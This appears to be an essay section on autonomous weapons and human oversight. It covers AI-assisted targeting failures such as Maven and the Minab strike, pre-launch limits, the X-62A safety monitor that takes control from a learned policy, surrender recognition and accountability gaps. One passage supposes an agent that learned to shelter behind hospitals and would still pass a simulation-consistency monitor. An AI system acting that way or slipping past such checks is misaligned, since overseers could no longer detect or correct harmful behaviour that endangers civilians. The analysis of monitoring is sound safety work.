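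Outsiders seldom learn how long anyone in a war spent checking a target. Early reports said that Israeli officers spent only seconds checking suspects proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues say these reports were probably wrong, and attribute the targeting errors to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019. Image recognition from the Pentagon's Project Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. Shabibi found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

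The deadliest recent failure to check a target may have had little to do with AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, mostly students (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon was using Maven, an AI system, to pick out priority targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Air Force Times reported. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the site probably came from a target list the military had compiled over decades.

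Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discusses reported preliminary findings that the strike on a school in Minab relied on outdated data. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that a proper check seems to have been feasible, since journalists identified the school from public sources.

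Minab is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, but it does show that a reviewer needs to check a target against something other than the old file that put it on the list, since the target will always match that file. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

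### Why armies want to do without supervision

Armies are interested in autonomy mostly for the situations in which supervision works worst.

Jamming prevents an operator from approving a strike, and a drone that attacks unless the operator vetoes it needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. If it carries on, the enemy's jamming makes it an unsupervised weapon, but if it turns back, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. With terminal guidance, as used in Ukraine, the operator picks a target such as a truck before the link fails, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. This is only a partial solution, because nobody can cancel the strike after the link fails, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck in the last ten seconds.

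Speed creates the same conflict. Hawley accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every shot. Such an attack is the best case for giving operators only a veto, or even less control, because a ballistic missile is hard to mistake for a civilian vehicle. But the case also depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, as the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 showed.

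Armies also hope to have one person command many weapons. Several air forces plan to have a fighter pilot direct a few uncrewed aircraft while flying. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot given a list of targets in quick succession could easily overlook a civilian aircraft on it. An army could keep supervision meaningful by giving each operator fewer drones, but it would then need more operators, and it bought the drones partly to reduce that number.

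### Limits set before launch

Limits on where and how long a drone can search work without a radio link, whatever the drone has learned. They reduce the number of things it can hit by mistake. If the number of civilian vehicles a drone meets is proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the search time, a drone that searches 500 square kilometres for three days will meet about 43,000 times as many as one that searches five square kilometres for ten minutes, a difference too large for any plausible improvement in image recognition to offset.

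Geographic limits depend on accurate, current information. A commander may choose an empty valley that evacuees later enter. Satellite spoofing can also make a drone calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it isn't. Time limits are more robust because the drone's internal clock needs no outside signal.

Limits on the type of target vary more in reliability. A weapon that can only home in on radar signals won't attack a bus, because buses don't transmit them. But a software rule that allows only "trucks" relies on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is meant to contain, so it won't protect a bus that the software mistakes for a truck.

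Self-deactivation stops a weapon from remaining dangerous after the fighting has moved on. The best precedent is the CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time, because 10% × 1% is 0.1%. A drone with a small battery already has a similar backup. But self-deactivation doesn't prevent a weapon from attacking the wrong target while it is still active, and a deactivated drone still contains explosives.

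### The X-62A's safety system

A separate monitor can limit how a learned policy flies an aircraft. The monitor is ordinary software that checks the aircraft's state many times a second and takes control from the policy if necessary.

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew real dogfights under AI control in 2023, has a safety system that monitors more than 200 limits. The system dates from the late 1990s, long before anyone put machine learning on the aircraft. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still seem to be going badly for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. Gray said this protection let the school rate every flight as low risk, although the software was "completely unproven".

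The learned agents needed some of these limits. They had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but the simulator had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added structural limits before the real flights. The pilots never had to take control from the AI on the 21 flights before the dogfights. Taken alone, that record would still be compatible with pilots having to take over on 13% of flights, which is a good reason to keep the monitor.

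A limit on altitude shows why this works. Suppose a drone must stay above a certain height and is diving at *v* metres a second. If it can slow its descent by *a* metres a second every second, and the monitor needs *τ* seconds to react, it will lose

*v*²/(2*a*) + *vτ*

metres before it levels out. With *v* = 20, *a* = 10 and *τ* = 0.1, that is 22 metres. If the lowest permitted height is 50 metres, the monitor must take over at 72. At 30 metres a second it must do so at 98. The monitor needs only height and speed, which sensors can measure. It doesn't matter whether the policy dived because of a flawed reward, an unfamiliar gust or an enemy's trick.

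Engineers have also tested a less abrupt monitor on an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It enforces limits on altitude, g-forces and location by changing the pilot's commands as little as possible.

A monitor is less useful if nobody is aboard to take over. An uncrewed fighter would need an automatic fallback, such as climbing and flying home, and its designers would have to make sure the fallback was safe too. In a real dogfight, an aircraft that suddenly flies straight and level is an easy target, so a military would be tempted to loosen the limits in wartime.

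In later X-62A tests, test pilot students also gave feedback on algorithms that check whether the AI flies as it did in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such a monitor might reveal distribution shift before the aircraft reached any fixed limit, but it would not show whether the simulated behaviour was acceptable. For example, an agent that had learned in simulation to shelter behind hospitals would pass the check if it did the same in reality.

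### Why surrender is harder than altitude

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds, as long as they don't fight or try to escape. No sensor measures whether someone meets these conditions. A rule that protects anyone with raised hands would miss a man too badly hurt to lift his arms, and might protect one who is about to throw a grenade. A soldier laying down a rifle moves much like a soldier picking one up, and a white cloth may be a flag, a bandage or laundry.

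Engineers could train the monitor to recognise surrender using pictures of people surrendering. But such pictures are rare, and the monitor would have the same weaknesses as the software it was checking. If it stopped attacks too readily, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and start shooting again once the drone had gone.

People recognise surrender better than autonomous weapons do, though not perfectly. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera, and the Ukrainians watching the video understood and guided him to their lines. A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people directly, as the ICRC proposes, would avoid much of the problem, but not all of it, because the driver of a military truck can surrender too.

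### Who is responsible for unforeseen acts

A commander is normally answerable for harm they intended or could have foreseen. If a commander sends a drone down a road that ambulances use, and it hits one, the fault is fairly clear. The fault is much less clear if the drone hit the ambulance because it had learned, without anyone knowing, to attack whatever moves.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons are unethical because a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death. The programmers are hard to blame if they warned that the system might choose wrongly, and the more it learns by itself, the less they control it. Blaming a commander would be unfair because the commander neither made the choice nor could control it. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compared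 the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are not responsible enough to take the blame themselves.

A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable seems to be at fault for releasing it, even if nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle over a wall into a busy street is to blame even though they can't foresee who will be hit. A court might not convict the commander, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some judges have accepted recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is rarely enough.

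The reply is weaker if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon. Suppose lawyers had approved the drone, testers had reported 300 trials without a failure, and the commander had kept to every limit. If an update then made the drone hit an ambulance, perhaps nobody was at fault. But the same could be true of a bomb with a jammed fin, and few people think that makes bombs unethical. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody has seriously tried to predict. An army could narrow the gap in responsibility by naming a person who answers for each software version.

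The two older cases suggest that blame is hard to assign even when a weapon does not learn. After the F/A-18 was lost, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because she or he had failed to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the investigating admiral recommended no disciplinary action, and the captain later received a medal. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. States can pay compensation without identifying a guilty person, but that does little to deter future commanders.

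### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Critics of Sparrow's argument can point out that commanders already send out soldiers whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Some soldiers panic, and a few murder prisoners, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it wrong to have an army.

Soldiers are usually considered responsible for their own crimes. If a private shoots a prisoner against orders, a court can hold the private accountable even if the commander could not have foreseen the crime. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, whereas a drone can do so only if an engineer anticipated the case.

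This answer is sound in principle but makes real armies look more accountable than they are. American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, and military courts convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in confinement, mostly under house arrest. A drone might at least leave camera footage and a record of its software version, whereas investigators of a massacre often have to rely on witnesses who are afraid or have something to hide. But these records help only if the drone can transmit them or someone recovers the wreck, and if the army that owns the drone is willing to hand them over.
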